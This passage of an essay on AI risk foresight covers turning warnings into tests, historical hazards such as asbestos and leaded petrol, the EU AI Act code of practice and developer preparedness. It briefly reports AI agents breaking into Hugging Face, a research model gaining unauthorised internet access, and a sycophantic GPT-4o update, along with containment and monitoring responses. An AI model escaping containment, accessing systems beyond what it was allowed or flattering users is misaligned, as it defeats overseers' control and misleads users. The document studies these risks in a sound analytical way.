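Conversion fails when a harm has too many causes. If trust declines in a country where griefbots are popular, no developer could work out how much of the decline griefbots caused. A developer could monitor something narrower, such as how many users talk to the griefbot for more than three hours a day, but that would measure use rather than harm.

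For catastrophes that may happen only once, an indicator that detects the event itself comes too late, so a frontier developer has to monitor precursors, such as an agent accessing a computer it was not supposed to use. This works only if someone has correctly guessed what the early stages would look like.

Other findings are moral questions that no test result would settle. For example, either the company or a legislature has to decide whether the company may imitate a dead person who never agreed to it.

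The agents in Fröhling and colleagues' study did best at listing broad social harms, which are often the hardest to turn into a test, a threat model or an indicator. The risk about the child and the toy came from a specialist who was thinking about a particular child. A developer that wants findings its engineers can use should judge a workshop more by how many of its systemic risks someone can convert in this way within a week than by how many it lists.

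## Whether foreseen harms are acted on

A developer can turn a warning into a good test, see the product fail and release it anyway. Some critics of foresight think this is the usual problem. They argue that somebody has nearly always described a serious harm in advance, and that prevention depends on who would pay for it and who would suffer without it. If they are right, better foresight workshops will do little to prevent disasters.

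Much of the historical evidence for this view comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of 14 hazards. According to its preface, the costs of prevention are usually easy to see, fall on particular people and come soon, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and mostly come later. The preface concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

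A simple calculation shows when better foresight could still help. Suppose that delaying a chatbot would cost its maker $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm to users, if the predicted harm is real. Let p be the probability that it is real, and s the share of the harm that the company would end up paying for through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A company that cares only about money will delay if:

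p × s × $100 million > $20 million

If s is 10 per cent, no forecast can change the company's decision. It won't delay even when the harm is certain, because delaying would save it only $10 million. If s is 50 per cent, the company will delay once p is above 40 per cent, so a test or workshop that raises its estimate from 20 to 60 per cent would change its decision. The critics are right about companies that bear little of the harm they cause, but other companies' decisions depend on both incentives and foresight.

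### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

The Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was harming workers. Britain did not regulate dust in asbestos factories until 1931, and it banned the last form of asbestos only in 1999.

Yet the same preface says of asbestos that "we were taken by surprise". Both statements can be true, because Deane warned about injuries from dust, but doctors didn't firmly link asbestos to mesothelioma until around 1960. The Agency expects that cancer to kill many thousands more Europeans. Deane's warning was incomplete, but it pointed to a remedy, less dust, that would have reduced both those injuries and the cancer. Likewise, a developer can justify a precaution without a full account of the harm if the precaution works against several versions of it.

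Leaded petrol, which the Agency covered in a second volume in 2013, fits the critics' view best. In 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General held a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. After about seven months of study, a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. The government left most of that research to the industry. Sales resumed in 1926, and the United States finished removing lead from petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

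Henderson foresaw the harm from leaded gasoline, how it would occur and why nobody would act in time, half a century before Collingridge described the same problem. Acting on the warning also required foresight, because one of the substitutes for lead, a chemical called MTBE, later leaked into groundwater.

Governments responded much faster to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Agency dates the warning to 1974, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Incentives help to explain the difference, because American shoppers turned away from aerosol sprays and manufacturers could eventually sell substitutes. But the forecast helped to change those incentives, since shoppers were responding to a scientific prediction made before anyone had found a hole in the ozone layer.

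These histories can't show how often people ignore good warnings. The Agency asked experts to look for early warnings about hazards already known to be real, and it left out harms that prompt action had prevented. Hindsight also makes Deane's report stand out more than it could have in 1898, when officials had to compare it with reports of other dangers.

### Four false alarms out of 88

The Agency's editors saw part of this problem. They asked industry representatives for cases where government precautions had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched the literature and interviewed experts for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and concluded that only four actually were false alarms.

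*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, defines a false alarm as a case in which a regulator suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. On the scale they borrowed from climate science, high confidence starts at 67 per cent. The paper also explains how they sorted the cases. In the last column of the table below, a false alarm doesn't require a regulator to have acted.

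| Hansen and Tickner's category | Example | False alarm in the broader sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third of cases) | Acid rain | No |
| "The jury is still out" (about a third) | Long-term use of mobile phones | Unknown when they wrote |
| Alarm without regulation | The MMR vaccine and autism | Yes |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | Nuclear power | Depends on the risk |
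| The remedy carried its own risk | Nitrites in cured meat | No |
| Regulatory false positive (four cases) | Swine flu in 1976 | Yes |

Hansen and Tickner define a false positive so strictly that the MMR scare doesn't count as one. A small study in 1998 suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism, and large studies later found no link. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because no regulator restricted the vaccine. But many British parents refused it, so the alarm did damage without any regulation. An AI company that withdrew a useful feature because of a similar scare would call it a false alarm.

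Four out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate, because the 88 cases are ones that critics of regulation had complained about, and most came from a few books. Nobody knows how many warnings regulators received over the same period, or how many of those were wrong. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with ignored warnings, but they show only that most of the critics' examples are poor ones.

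The swine flu case also shows that acting on a false alarm is not necessarily foolish. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came.

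The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the 1976 vaccination programme could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent. But that calculation leaves out the harm done by the vaccine. Officials stopped the programme in December 1976 after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis, and some of them died.

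One member of the government's advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to some experts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had good reason, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before massive outbreaks began. But the committee never properly discussed the idea, so it didn't consider a compromise, such as sending the vaccine to clinics and agreeing on how many confirmed cases would start the injections.

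### The NeurIPS impact statements

AI researchers have tried making foresight compulsory. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The organisers dropped the separate statement the next year and moved its questions into a checklist.

Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of the 2020 statements and found that authors differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected all of the statements, concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives and clear guidance. The incentives in 2020 were weak because authors wrote the statement after finishing the research and had little to gain from describing a serious harm in detail.

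The organisers also sent a small number of technically strong papers to ethics reviewers and rejected a few of them. Those authors faced consequences because the reviewers could influence the decision, not because of the statement. Neither group of researchers measured whether writing a statement changed what anyone worked on afterwards, so the requirement may have had benefits they missed. The requirement also applied to individual papers, and most of their authors had no control over how companies would use the results.

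### Foresight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, a company that signs agrees to do the following:

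1. It identifies risks through a structured process that takes account of past incidents and near misses. It must also cover the four risks in OpenAI's framework, whatever the process finds.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk and uses them to model how the harm could happen.
3. It sets measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimates when it will have a model that passes its current highest tier.
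4. It goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary.

This links foresight to decisions more strongly than most of the exercises in the historical record did. The chapter also requires a safety margin, and mentions that the margin could allow for the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company can know this accuracy only by checking its old predictions against what happened.

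The duties give companies a lot of discretion, however. The number of scenarios and their detail need only be "appropriate". Companies can also choose how to gather background information, and the options include web searches and literature reviews as well as forecasts, expert panels and public consultations. A company could therefore satisfy much of this part with a few pages of desk research.

Most leading developers have signed the Code of Practice. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a news briefing, reported 29 signatories in February, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models on the market before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply.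 There has been little time to see whether enforcement makes a difference.

Outsiders can see only part of what the signatories do. OpenAI states in the public summary of its framework that it develops risk scenarios and threat models, but the summary doesn't include the scenarios or any estimate of when OpenAI's models will reach the next tier. The summary also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area, although the code requires measurable tiers for that risk. The code requires signatories to give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted version, so officials may have seen much more.

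Whether the AI Office can make good use of it is less certain. The independent experts who led the drafting warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" there to follow frontier AI development and work out what it meant for the office. They asked for a foresight unit with strong technical staff. The office has since discussed with signatories how evidence from real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such evidence would help more with harms that have begun to appear than with those that haven't.

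### Rehearsing the day after

AI companies also run exercises that no law requires. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut people off from financial services, the internet or even power and water.

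The planning included red teaming for worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance that regulation would pass at the time. They wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster, and expected Democrats to move quickly to shut AI down. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company runs preparedness exercises for a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

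These exercises test a company's response more than its foresight and, as Curi describes them, they rehearse only part of that response. A company needs to know who can shut off a rogue agent outside working hours at least as much as it needs to know which senators to call. OpenAI has a separate plan for how staff detect, investigate and contain safety incidents. Under that plan, the company may hold a review afterwards to deal with unfinished actions "if needed". This is a loose commitment, given how many actions British officials left unfinished before Covid-19.

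Political planning can still be useful. Legislators often write laws in a hurry after a disaster, and a proposal thought through beforehand may be better than an improvised one. But the companies would be proposing rules for themselves, so legislators would need advice from people with other interests.

### Publicity or precaution?

Lawson complains that companies use such exercises as marketing, and a related suspicion is that they use them to justify what they have already decided. The political aims that Curi describes give some support to both views, as does the companies' record on promises that are expensive to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Companies can show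 the public their watermarks, while most security work is expensive and invisible, but the study doesn't prove that this was the reason.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence that developers do sometimes act on foreseen harms. The company extended its monitoring in August 2026, before it was sure that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold. That threshold covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing. A company that wanted only publicity could have chosen a measure that needed less. Once OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached the threshold, it also required stronger safeguards for the release.

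This case is limited evidence about foresight for two reasons. The forecast came from testing an existing model and covered only the next few weeks. OpenAI had also begun to rewrite its framework while Astra was approaching the threshold, and a company that can change a rule at that point may be tempted to weaken it, though OpenAI did apply the existing threshold here.

A forecast can also change a release and still be wrong, as probably happened with GPT-2. OpenAI took its forecast seriously enough to delay releasing the larger versions, but the delay doesn't show that the forecast was good, and some researchers accused the company of seeking attention.

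Developers make some changes in response to accidents more than forecasts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face about two months earlier, and that incident had not been enough to prevent a second containment failure.

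OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases, and it requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Reviewers could consider warnings from a foresight workshop while the company still has a choice about whether to proceed, but a review can become a formality if no model ever fails it.

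One way to tell whether a foresight exercise informs a decision or only justifies it is to ask beforehand what result would change the plan. For example, a company might agree to postpone a release if two of three outside experts think a scenario is plausible and no existing safeguard would stop it. If managers can't name any result that would make them delay, the exercise isn't informing the decision, though it may still be useful as training.

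### Owners, triggers and outsiders

Warnings seem more likely to lead to action when a particular person or team has to deal with them. After the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, no public body took charge of the research a committee recommended. The British health department never assigned the actions from its 2016 coronavirus exercise to anyone.

It isn't always clear who at an AI company is responsible for a warning until it has been dealt with. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says the team still exists. Its May 2026 framework names the head of preparedness as one of several people who can propose changes to the rules, which is different from being responsible for a warning.

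An owner also needs the authority to act. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the internal advisory group can ask for more tests or stronger protections but can't require them, so it is important to record when and why the company's leaders reject a recommendation.

Agreeing on a trigger beforehand helps because people argue about evidence differently once they know what they stand to lose. OpenAI had defined its threshold before Astra existed, so the discussion in August was mainly about whether the model met it. OpenAI had no such threshold for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, so its testers' doubts were easy to outweigh. The swine flu committee also lacked a trigger, in its case for holding back until the danger was clearer. A good trigger should specify what happens whether the evidence is weak or strong.

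Triggers tied to specific harms work only if someone has already named those harms. For harms no one has named, a company could set a procedural trigger, such as a rule that any employee or outside tester who reports a new kind of serious harm gets a written answer before release. This wouldn't guarantee a good decision, but it would make the warning harder to overlook.

*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes that independent auditors verify companies' claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Its list of risks covers the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, except those that didn't involve frontier AI or did little harm. This somewhat supports the view that naming harms is no longer the main difficulty. But one of the list's categories, "emergent social phenomena", could include almost any social harm, which makes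 it too broad for a developer to build a safeguard from.

OpenAI's embedded assessors come closer to this kind of audit than occasional outside testing does. According to OpenAI, the protocols cover disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. The rules on publication may matter most, because a company can more easily ignore an unpublished finding. But OpenAI chose the four organisations itself, and the programme is too new to have a track record.

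Scrutiny also has to continue after the first review. The committee on leaded petrol looked at the question only once, although the harm built up over decades. American regulators did better with cured meat in the late 1970s, after scientists found that the nitrites in bacon could form chemicals that cause cancer. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead of banning them, the US Department of Agriculture in 1978 required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. The department tested the bacon in stages and helped factories that had problems. Within a year of the start of testing, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals.

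In the bacon case, someone was responsible for acting, the limit was measurable, and outsiders checked regularly. But there was also a cheap remedy that left producers free to sell bacon, so the case can't show how much the other conditions contributed. A warning about a frontier model may have no such remedy, and the company may have to choose between accepting the risk and giving up much of the product's value. OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra was expensive, but it still let the company plan a release.
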